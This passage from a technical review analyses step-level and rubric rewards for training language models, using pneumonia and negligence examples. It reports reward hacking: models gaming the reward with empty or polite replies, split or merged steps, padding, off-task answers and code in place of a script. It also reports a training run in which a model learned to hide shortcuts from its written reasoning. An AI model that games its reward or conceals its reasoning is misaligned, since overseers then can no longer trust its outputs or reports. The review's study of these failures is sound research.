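Other reward models do penalise solutions for errors that are later corrected. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) gave three of them mathematical solutions that all ended in the right answer. Some solutions had no errors, and others contained an error that was later corrected. The best reward model accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the corrected ones. For the other two, the acceptance rate fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%.

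Their remedy is to label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and as right if it corrects the error or starts a new and sound approach. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the steps by these rules, and human checkers agreed with 96.3% of its labels. Using the resulting reward model to choose among 64 solutions gave 81.6% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. Not all of this gain comes from the new rules, since labelling the steps after the first error raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 79.2% in a comparison on less data.

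The rules also don't cover steps that neither build on an earlier error nor correct it, and these matter in medicine. The chain that prescribes amoxicillin ends by arranging a follow-up visit, which a judge could easily call right. Since Yang and colleagues use the last step's score as the chain score, the dangerous chain would then score high. Each step in a mathematical solution usually uses the one before, but a treatment plan has several independent parts, so getting one right doesn't fix an error in another.

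### Giving repair its own probability

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add repair to CRM's formula. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability *b* is the chance that the step introduces an error into a valid chain, and the repair probability *c* is the chance that it fixes a chain with an unresolved error. If *v* is the probability that the chain is currently valid, then

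new *v* = *v*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *v*)*c*.

When *c* = 0, this is CRM's product. Suppose *v* is 0.09 after the amoxicillin step. If the next step cites the allergy and changes the drug, with *b* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.90, *v* rises to 0.90. If the next step gives the usual dose instead, with *c* = 0.02, *v* rises only to about 0.10.

Repair improved accuracy on mathematics problems. Setting *c* to zero lowered it from 72.2% to 68.9% in guided search and from 74.4% to 73.6% in best-of-N selection.

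This formula still allows risk compensation if its repair probabilities are too high. For example, if the model gives three routine steps a *c* of 0.20 each, *v* rises from 0.09 to 0.50 even though nobody has dealt with the allergy.

One reason to expect such mistakes in medicine is the training data. Gan and colleagues train partly on chains that have only a label for the final answer. If the model marks an early step as wrong in a chain with the right answer, it can fit the label only by treating some later step as a repair. That is usually correct in mathematics, but in a pneumonia chain that answers only "what is the diagnosis?", the model would learn to mark a repair where none was made.

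The other reason is that the formula carries little forward after training. The influence of the old *v* on the new one is 1 − *b* − *c*, and its median across steps was only 0.092. A difference of 0.80 before a typical step therefore shrinks to about 0.07 after it. The score can still stay low, because the model processes the whole chain again at every step and may still detect the error. But if a routine step looks sound and the model fails to detect the earlier error, the formula does little to keep the score low.

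### Correctable and irrecoverable errors

Another approach is to decide when an error occurs whether it deserves a lasting penalty. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with DataPRM, a reward model for AI systems that analyse data by writing and running code. DataPRM gives 1 to a correct step, 0.5 to a correctable error and 0 to an irrecoverable error.

A typical correctable error is guessing the wrong name for a column in a data file. The program stops with an error message, and the system looks up the right name. Ordinary reward models often treat such steps as fatal. They also miss what Qiu and colleagues call silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, the system reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, but the zone wasn't there. The reward model marked the step as correct. DataPRM can catch such errors because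 it runs its own code to inspect the data and the results.

On DABStep, a set of data-analysis questions, DataPRM picked a correct answer from 16 candidates 40.9% of the time. Majority voting reached 38.0%, and a mathematics reward model 18 times its size reached 29.1%. Without the middle score of 0.5, DataPRM's accuracy was 39.8%, so that score accounts for a small part of its advantage. The labels are fairly reliable, since the language model that assigned the three scores matched human experts in 86% of 100 spot checks.

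DataPRM still allows compensation. When Qiu and colleagues use it in training, they weight the average step score and the final answer equally. A five-step chain with one irrecoverable error and four correct steps averages 0.8, while one with three correctable errors and two correct steps averages 0.7, even if it corrects all three errors. If both reach the right answer, the chain with the irrecoverable error gets the higher reward.

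The distinction between correctable and silent errors is still useful in medicine and law, but it doesn't transfer directly. A wrong column name is correctable because the computer immediately returns an error message. A chain that prescribes amoxicillin gets no such message, so in written reasoning the prescription is a silent error. It would be more correctable if the system sent each proposed drug to a program that checks it against the allergy list and returns a warning. Whether an error is correctable therefore depends on the checks around the language model as well as on the error itself.

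DataPRM also gives the 0.5 for an error the system could correct but hasn't yet. That is reasonable for a wrong column name, since the analysis can't continue without the right one. But a prescription chain can finish without ever returning to the allergy, so the penalty for a critical error should stay until the system corrects it.

### What a repair must show

A model that changes its answer does not always correct its error. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason in internal states rather than in written steps. These models were more accurate on questions where they switched answers, but only 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) grades every return to an earlier point on a four-level scale, from invalid to perfect, instead of counting each one as a success.

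For a critical error, the penalty should be lifted only if the chain meets all the conditions in this table.

| The chain must | Pneumonia | Negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the error | Says that amoxicillin is a penicillin and that the patient has had anaphylaxis | Says that the limitation period ended last month |
| Withdraw the faulty advice | Cancels amoxicillin instead of leaving it as an option | Stops advising the client to sue as if the claim were in time |
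| Replace it with something sound | Chooses a suitable drug from another class | Checks whether an exception extends the period |
| Redo whatever depended on it | Gives the dose and warnings for the new drug | Revises the estimate of costs and prospects |
| Do so before anyone acts | Corrects the order before it reaches the pharmacy | Corrects the advice before the client rejects a settlement |

The first condition is the easiest to relax, because a chain that drops amoxicillin without comment and prescribes a safe drug is also safe to follow. But a repair is much easier to verify when the chain includes an explicit reason for it. The judge model that Xie and colleagues use to find corrections in sampled continuations could also check for repairs. It would have to check the final advice too, because a chain can mention the allergy and still end with the amoxicillin dose.

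The last condition matters most for systems that act while they reason. If a system has already sent a prescription, correcting the error two steps later improves the text but may be too late to prevent harm to the patient.

Once a chain meets the conditions, the scoring system can leave out the withdrawn steps and score the rest. The repaired chain should score no higher than it would have without the mistake, because otherwise a language model in training could learn to make mistakes in order to fix them.

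The mistaken step should keep its low score. Two training methods encourage the model to repair a mistake without encouraging it to make one. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) gives the model a reasoning chain that contains an error and trains it only on the continuation that recovers, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce the error. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains the model to prefer a continuation that corrects the wrong step over one that builds on it.

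Every check for repairs adds another way to miss an error. If a reward model catches 75% of critical errors and the repair check wrongly clears 20% of those, the system stops only 60% of all critical errors. For critical errors, the check should therefore leave the penalty in place unless the error has clearly been repaired.

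## Training a language model on step rewards

Best-of-N selection can only return a chain that the language model has already written, whereas in reinforcement learning the model can also find new ways to raise its reward. If a routine step such as arranging a follow-up visit reliably earns 0.95, while choosing the right drug is hard, adding routine steps is the easiest way to raise the total. The model then learns to produce the compensation that occurs by chance in ranking.

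### How a step gets its credit

Reinforcement learning usually judges a step by its return, which adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

return of step *t* = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. To calculate a step's advantage, the algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly what the model normally achieves, from the return. Training then makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

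In the five-step amoxicillin chain that scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.95, the dangerous prescription at step three has a return of 2.00 if γ is 1. The safe prescription in the plain chain, which scores 0.75 at every step, has a return of 2.25. But adding one more routine step to the amoxicillin chain raises the dangerous prescription's return to 2.95. Discounting at γ = 0.9 doesn't solve this, because the dangerous prescription in the longer chain still has a return of 2.42, compared with 2.03 for the safe one.

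Many recent systems use a simpler method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of chains for the same question, and each chain gets the advantage

(chain reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every step in the chain gets this advantage. If the chain reward is the average step score, the original amoxicillin chain gets 0.78 and the plain chain gets 0.75. In a group of only these two, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the amoxicillin prescription more likely along with the sound steps around it. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lead of 0.03 the same effect as a lead of 0.30.

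In training, then, good steps have offset an error if the step that contains it ends up with a positive advantage.

### The worst future step instead of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up future rewards is the main reason training on step rewards goes wrong. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Each step up to and including the worst one has the worst step's reward as its return. Later steps have a return of 0, so they can't make up for the worst step.

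PURE gets this result without changing the training algorithm. It transforms the rewards first and then adds them up as usual:

*r*ᵢ\* = *r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(−*r*₁/*T*) + … + exp(−*r*ₙ/*T*)].

The factor after *r*ᵢ is a weight, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. The lower a step's reward, the larger its weight. As the temperature *T* approaches 0, the weight of the step with the lowest reward approaches 1, and the sum approaches that reward.

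The rule becomes less strict as the temperature *T* rises. At 0.1, the value that Cheng and colleagues used in training, the transformed rewards of the amoxicillin chain add up to 0.10. At 1, they add up to 0.64, and compensation returns in longer chains. If all its other steps score 0.95, the amoxicillin chain scores higher than the plain one once it has nine steps. At 0.1, this would take about 16,000 steps.

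One of their training examples shows how the sum affects what a model learns. The problem is to rotate a complex number around a point. The chain has three steps of thinking about the problem and six of solving it, and the reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. This illustration sets *T* to 1 and uses no baseline, so the return equals the advantage.

| Step | Reward | Advantage with the sum | Advantage with PURE |
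|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training on the sum of the step rewards makes all the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, so the model learns to think about problems without solving them. A medical model trained this way might learn to summarise the patient's history and list considerations without ever choosing a drug. PURE makes every step less likely and lowers the probability of the first wrong step the most.

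The experiments used about 8,000 mathematics problems. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged around 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, the same model reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% it reached when trained only on whether the final answer was right. On one of the tests, training with step rewards reached the same accuracy as training on final answers alone in about 30% as many training steps.

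Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this gain comes from one test of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. With two other language models, adding the answers raised the five-test average by 2 to 3 points, so it probably helps, but by less than the rise to 53.3% suggests.

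### How a model gets around the minimum

Using the minimum step reward delays reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. Reward hacking is when a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step rewards alone, the share of correct answers fell sharply at training step 270 while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The reward model scores each step without information about whether more will follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores, and there were no substantive steps whose low scores could bring down the minimum.

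This is a serious weakness for medicine, where most of the severe errors in the NOHARM cases were omissions. Advice to "discuss this with your doctor" could have a very high minimum step reward. In mathematics, known answers kept training stable because an empty reply is always wrong. The medical equivalent would be a list of actions the advice must include.

Checking final answers also misses some problems. In another run, which doubled the weight of the step rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates.

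### Credit for the steps before the first error

PURE also makes the steps before the worst one less likely. In the pneumonia chain, it would penalize a correct diagnosis because a dangerous prescription follows. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this with Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses the reward model only to find the first error.

VPPO first checks the final answer. If the answer is right, the whole chain gets a value of 1. If it is wrong, VPPO finds the first step that scores below 0.8. The steps before it get 0.5, and that step and all later ones get 0. VPPO then subtracts the average value of the group's chains, so a value of 0 becomes a penalty.

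Suppose a group has two chains with right answers and two with wrong ones, and the first error in each wrong chain comes after 40% of the text. The chains' average rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the group mean is 0.6. The right chains get an advantage of 0.4, the sound beginnings of the wrong chains get −0.1, and the rest of each wrong chain gets −0.6. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues raise a negative advantage on a sound beginning to 0. If all four chains were wrong, with the first error at the same point, the sound beginnings would get 0.3 and the rest −0.2. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from such a group, because every chain has the same reward.

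The correct steps at the start of a failed chain are worth keeping. Of 3,000 failed chains, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. Liu and colleagues also looked at 30 competition problems and found eight that the model had failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed attempt.

They compared VPPO with training on final answers alone and with training on a reward that mixes the final answer with the average step score. The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight mathematics tests.

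| Language model | Final answer only | With average step score | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

VPPO's gains are modest but consistent. Using the average step score did worse than using no step scores with all three models. Adding the average step score to a reward that already works may therefore reduce accuracy as well as allow compensation.

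In VPPO, sound steps after an error earn nothing, so a sensible follow-up visit can't make up for the amoxicillin prescription. But this rule applies only if the final answer is wrong. If the question is about the diagnosis and the chain ends with the correct answer, pneumonia, every step earns the full reward, including the prescription, and the reward model isn't used. For medicine or law, the rule should apply whenever the chain contains a critical error, even if the final answer is right.

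The threshold would also need adjusting. Liu and colleagues chose 0.8 because it worked best for finding errors in mathematics. Every sound step in the plain pneumonia chain scores 0.75, so a threshold of 0.8 would mark the first step as an error.

### Splitting and merging steps

The first version of VPPO rewarded every step before the first error, and the model learned to split its reasoning into many small steps. If a long step contains a mistake near the end, splitting it lets the correct part be rewarded. Liu and colleagues reduced this step inflation by leaving the last part of the reasoning before the first error unrewarded, usually a stretch as long as the question. They acknowledge that this length won't suit every task.

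Step inflation is easier to see in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). One of the rewards tested there is

0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict on the whole solution,

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The model learned to break simple operations into many steps. A problem that it solved in 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later on, with basic additions spread over several of them. If one step is wrong, going from 19 to 39 steps raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. This adds only about 0.01 to the reward, but GRPO can turn even a difference this small into a large advantage if the chains in a group are otherwise alike.

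A model can also raise its reward by merging steps. When Rahman and colleagues divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into a single step. An early version of PURE had the same problem because its baseline penalized chains with more steps. Adding or merging steps to gain reward becomes harder if a separate program divides the text by content, for example into one step per clinical decision, instead of relying on the model's own step labels.

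ScalePRM also provides an extreme case of compensation. Without strict rules on answer format, the language model attempted the problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve. The reward model gave these responses full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

Of the four rewards in ScalePRM, the most accurate (44.0% on three tests) compares each step's label with the advantage of the whole chain. If a chain does well but one of its steps is wrong, that step's advantage becomes 0. The amoxicillin prescription would then not become more likely just because the rest of the chain is good, but it wouldn't become less likely either, as a critical error should. The method also depends on the reward model detecting the error. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew so long that the reward model flagged few of their steps.

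### Step rewards for medical models

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, train models that answer open questions about medical images. They found that the earlier a chain first goes wrong, the more likely its answer is to be wrong. Their method, MRPO, therefore penalizes early mistakes more heavily. A judge model marks each step as valid or invalid, and if the final answer is wrong, MRPO multiplies the penalty on an invalid step by

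exp(1 − (*k* − 1)/(*K* − 1)),

where *k* is the step's position in a chain of *K* steps. This factor falls from 2.72 for the first step to 1 for the last. Valid steps in the same chain get a positive advantage.

Before training, 58.6% of first failures came in the early part of the chain. MRPO reduced this share to 13.4%, while ordinary GRPO reduced it to 21.6%. These figures describe only where first failures occur, and the share in the late part rose from 12.3% to 46.5%, so some errors may have moved instead of disappearing. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and assessed the failures, which may bias the results in MRPO's favor. Across four language models, MRPO was only 0.4 to 1.1 points more accurate than GRPO.

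Penalizing early errors more heavily makes sense for images, because misreading a scan can undermine every later step. It makes less sense for treatment or legal advice, where the decisive step often comes late. In the negligence chain, the advice to sue after the deadline is the last step, so it would get the smallest penalty.

MRPO's overall reward can also hide a critical error. It adds a score for the answer, the average step score and a penalty for chains that are too short or too long. One invalid step in ten lowers the reward by 0.1, which a closer match between the model's answer and the reference answer can offset. If the answer counts as right, MRPO doesn't single out invalid steps, so the amoxicillin prescription in a chain with the right diagnosis would get the same advantage as the rest of the chain.

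Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward a model for following the stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, judging it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. A judge model checks each step against the criteria for its stage. Training then uses

advantage of a step = outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage.

The outcome advantage depends on whether the final answer is right. The process advantage compares a step with other steps the model wrote in a similar situation.

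Compared with training on outcomes alone, FaithMed raised average accuracy on seven medical tests from 41.0% to 47.8% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 56.5% to 61.2% for one with 4 billion. When Zhang and colleagues gave the process reward to the whole reasoning chain instead of to individual steps, accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8%, so most of the gain came from rewarding steps individually.

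The reasoning also improved, though from a low level. The larger model's score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, and its score for reviewing the decision rose from 9.0 to 19.1.

The process advantage has a weight of only 0.05, however, so it can rarely reverse the outcome advantage. If four of eight chains reach the right answer, each of those four gets an outcome advantage of +1. In a comparison of eight steps, even the worst possible step can be only about 2.6 standard deviations below the mean, which lowers its advantage by 0.13. A dangerous prescription in a chain with the right diagnosis would therefore still have an advantage of 0.87. The process advantage determines the total advantage by itself only when all the chains are right or all are wrong, because the outcome advantage is then 0.

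A larger weight on the process advantage would increase its influence, but it would also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. It wouldn't remove compensation within a step, because the process reward averages several criteria. A step could fail the criterion about the patient's allergy and still score well on the others.

### Step rewards for legal models

Predicting a prison sentence requires a model to weigh many facts about a case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, present MSR², a system for Chinese criminal cases that can look up statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines as it reasons. During training, its reward is

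0.8 × outcome + 0.2 × process.

The outcome score is 1 if the predicted sentence falls in the correct range, out of ten, and 0 otherwise. The process score is a judge model's rating of how well the system identified the factors that affect the sentence, such as the amount stolen or a confession.

After 140 training steps, accuracy on a separate set of cases was higher with the process reward (38.4%) than without it (36.2%). The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with those of legal experts, not far below the 0.64 among the experts themselves.

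But a chain that gets every factor wrong still receives 0.8 if it lands in the right range, while a chain with perfect factors and the wrong range receives 0.2. Legal errors can also cancel each other out. In one of the paper's cases, a man in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan, confessed and compensated the victim. The local guidelines class this amount as "huge", which means three to ten years in prison, and the court gave him three years because of the mitigating factors. A chain that treated the amount as "large", with a maximum of three years, and overlooked the mitigating factors could reach the same sentence and receive the full outcome reward despite two serious mistakes.

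Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, train a model to answer legal exam questions. Its reward is

0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity.

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. A judge model scores the legal validity of the reasoning as a whole as 0, 1 or 2. The maximum total reward is 1.2. A correctly formatted response gets 1.0 if its answer is right but its legal validity is 0, and 0.3 if its answer is wrong but its legal validity is 2. Because legal validity isn't a step reward, it also doesn't identify which step was wrong.

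Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the model's average on three legal benchmarks from 48.0% to 50.4%. In a separate comparison, adding legal validity to the other two terms made the model learn faster and reach higher accuracy. Cai and colleagues evaluated only the model's outputs against reference answers, not its step-by-step reasoning, so it is unknown whether the added term also improved the reasoning.

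The low weight on reasoning in both systems is understandable, because a judge model makes mistakes, while the court's sentence or the official exam answer is known. But a developer who wants to prevent critical errors can't rely on a small bonus for good reasoning, because the model can earn most of the reward without reasoning well.

### When the error disappears from the text

A more basic objection to all of these methods is that penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may teach it to leave errors out of the text while still making them.

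Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a similar training run. Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

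The finding doesn't show that penalties on factual errors have the same effect. A model takes a shortcut because doing so increases its reward, so it still has an incentive to take the shortcut after it is penalized for mentioning it. A false belief about a drug usually brings no reward by itself, so a model penalized for stating it may learn the correct fact instead. Google's figures also come from a single training run and concern shortcuts, not medical or legal mistakes.

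The risk is greater if the rest of the reward favours a conclusion that depends on the error. Suppose the final-answer reward favours amoxicillin because it is the standard treatment for pneumonia. One chain states that the patient has had anaphylaxis after penicillin but prescribes amoxicillin anyway. A reward model would probably give the prescribing step a low score. If the language model deletes the mention of the allergy, the prescription is just as dangerous, but the text no longer contradicts itself. Reward models often miss omissions, so the deletion could easily raise the reward.

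The heaviest penalties should fall on the advice itself, with much lighter ones, if any, on the reasoning that leads to it. A penalty for prescribing a drug on the patient's allergy list applies whatever the reasoning mentions, and so does a penalty for advising a client to bring a claim when the dates in the file show that the deadline has passed. The model can avoid such penalties only by giving safe advice or none, and a separate requirement to answer the question can deal with non-answers.

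Developers who penalize reasoning errors should track errors in the reasoning and in the final advice separately during training. If errors become rarer in the reasoning but not in the advice, the model is probably learning to leave them out of the reasoning it writes down.

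## Rules under which one failure cancels the credit

A gate, or veto, sets a score to zero when a required condition fails. In its simplest form,

final score = *g* × ordinary score,

where *g* is 1 if the answer passes every critical check and 0 if it fails any of them. If the five-step amoxicillin chain fails an allergy check, its average score drops from 0.78 to 0, and no number of good steps can raise it again. Taking the minimum step score also prevents offsetting, but the minimum reacts to any weak step, while a gate reacts only to errors on the critical list.

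Most of the evidence on gates comes from rubrics rather than step-level reward models. With a rubric, a judge model checks a whole answer against written criteria. High scores offset low ones by the same arithmetic in both cases, but omissions are easier to catch with a rubric because a criterion can specify something the answer should contain.

### Higher scores and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) is the most direct study of offsetting in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions that each came with a checklist, typically of 20 to 30 criteria. The reward was the usual weighted sum,

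*R* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

cut off at 0 and 1. Here *s* is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid.

They then tested the model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. Coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training checklists. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that practising clinicians wrote and that were not used in training. These measure whether the reply gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

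Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that the model had improved. Two judge models that compared the replies without any criteria also preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of decided comparisons and the other in 94%.

One test message reads only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the clinicians' two criteria for this case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

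The explanation in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is that a sum awards a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. A reminder to drink enough water can earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency, and the model can produce the reminder almost every time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already reported that training on medical and science rubrics can make answers worse overall, and suspected that the rubrics left out important kinds of failure. The two explanations are compatible, because a sum can reward padding only if no criterion penalizes it.

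### Groups of criteria that stand or fall together

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it:

group score = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

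*R* = (*W*₁ × group score 1 + … + *W*ₖ × group score *K*) / (*W*₁ + … + *W*ₖ).

For each criterion, *q* is 1 if the answer shows a desirable behaviour or avoids an undesirable one. *W* is the total weight of the criteria in a group, ignoring minus signs. In practice, the judge reads a description of the whole group and returns a single yes or no, without multiplying anything.

This changes what the model gains by getting better at one criterion. Let *p* be the probability that the model meets a criterion, and suppose the criteria are independent. The expected reward then rises with *p* at the rate

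(the group's share of the total weight) × (the product of *p* for the other criteria in the group).

If four equally weighted criteria carry 20% of the reward and their scores are summed, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it is worth 5 points out of 100, whatever else the answer contains. If one failure cancels the credit for all four, the same improvement is worth 14.6 points when the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but only about half a point when it meets each of them 30% of the time. Easy points scattered across groups therefore lose most of their value. The drawback is that a model that is bad at a whole group gets very little reward for its first improvements there.

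Each group's description also ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit even if the answer does everything else. These clauses can cover behaviour that no criterion mentions, like recommending an unnecessary high-risk test.

One training question comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric sorts its 32 criteria into four groups with these weights:

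| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that fails to recognise the emergency but satisfies the other three groups still gets 174 of 233 points, or 75%. The group for possible causes counts twice as much as the group for recognising the emergency, because a group's weight depends on the number of criteria it contains and their weights. ProRubric therefore prevents offsetting within a group but not between groups. To prevent other groups from offsetting a missed emergency, a developer would have to multiply the whole reward by the emergency group's score.

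The emergency group also shows how a gate can be too strict. An answer fails the group if it omits advice not to eat or drink before being examined, so one that tells the patient to go straight to hospital but leaves this out gets 0 for the group, the same as one that tells the patient to wait at home. Before this group could be used as a veto on the whole answer, its conditions would need to be limited to critical errors.

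### Which changes helped

The researchers trained the same model with several variants of the reward, three times each. The table gives average scores.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
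| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The lower limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length was not the main problem. The researchers also tripled the weight of the critical criteria and gave no weight to duplicates and formatting rules, but appropriateness stayed as low as before. This second result is perhaps more important for developers, because giving a critical item more weight is the obvious first fix.

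Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is good evidence that the way the criteria were combined caused part of the loss.

The evidence for gates is weaker, because partial credit did as well as all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single score from 1 to 10 for the whole checklist, which contains no gate. None of these variants rewards criteria separately, and the differences among them are about as large as those between repeated runs of the same variant. The researchers therefore don't claim that requiring every criterion in a group is the best rule.

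Every variant also made the model's answers less appropriate than they were before training. ProRubric still adds up scores across its groups, so extra material still raises the total, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. A penalty for drifting from the untrained model brought ProRubric's appropriateness back up to 53.6, but coverage then rose only to 28.4. The pattern was similar with an 8-billion-parameter model, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the sum and 45.8 with ProRubric.

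Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the experiment, training on the sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, while the score with ProRubric was still 50.3. Stopping early may therefore be a useful precaution, provided the developer measures appropriateness separately from the reward.

The model did best when the researchers trained it to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, instead of using the rubric as a reward. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage matched ProRubric's. The imitation-trained model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, the medical exam, while ProRubric lost almost nothing. Still, a medical developer with a good set of answers should probably try imitation before reinforcement learning on a rubric.

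A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both coverage and appropriateness. On a sample labeled by physicians, it agreed with the physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). It matched the physicians on emergency referrals but did worse on complex replies (0.45 against 0.57). A second judge gave much lower scores throughout. It also ranked ProRubric above the sum (20.3 against 14.4), but it put the word-for-word grouping slightly ahead of ProRubric, at 22.4. The evidence that ProRubric beats the sum is therefore stronger than the evidence that rewriting the criteria helps.

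### Vetoes on a whole answer

A stricter design applies the gate to the total. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, do this for questions about images. Their method, RLR³, divides criteria into essential and additional ones and uses the reward

*R* = *m* × (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ).

The mask *m* is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise *m* is 1. A second mask removes the reward from answers with format violations, such as endless repetition. An answer can still earn a reward if one essential criterion is only partly met, but additional detail can't make up for a failed one.

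Rescaling scores before applying such a mask can let failing answers through and reject good ones. RLR³ rescales each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same question, so that small differences become easier to learn from. Yu and colleagues designed the rescaling so that a group in which every answer fails can't reach full credit, but by their formula the best of several failing answers can still be rescaled from 0.4 to 0.5, just enough to pass the mask. The mask can also remove a good answer's whole reward. If every answer does well on two essential criteria and the best scores 0.98 on both, an answer that scores 0.95 on both can be rescaled to 0.5 on both and fail the mask. A yes-or-no check, such as whether the drug is on the allergy list, avoids both problems because its scores are already 0 or 1. For graded criteria, applying the mask before rescaling would be safer.

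Across 15 benchmarks, RLR³ scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training on final answers, depending on the training data. These comparisons changed the criteria, the scoring and the mask together, so they don't show how much the mask contributed.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, did test a veto separately. During training, their system compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a loophole in the criteria, the system rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. In one case, a user asked for a sports broadcast script and the model returned Python code, because the criterion only required "a script". The new criteria act as vetoes:

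*R* = (share of criteria met) × *v*₁ × *v*₂ × …,

where each *v* is 1 if the answer respects a veto and 0 if it doesn't.

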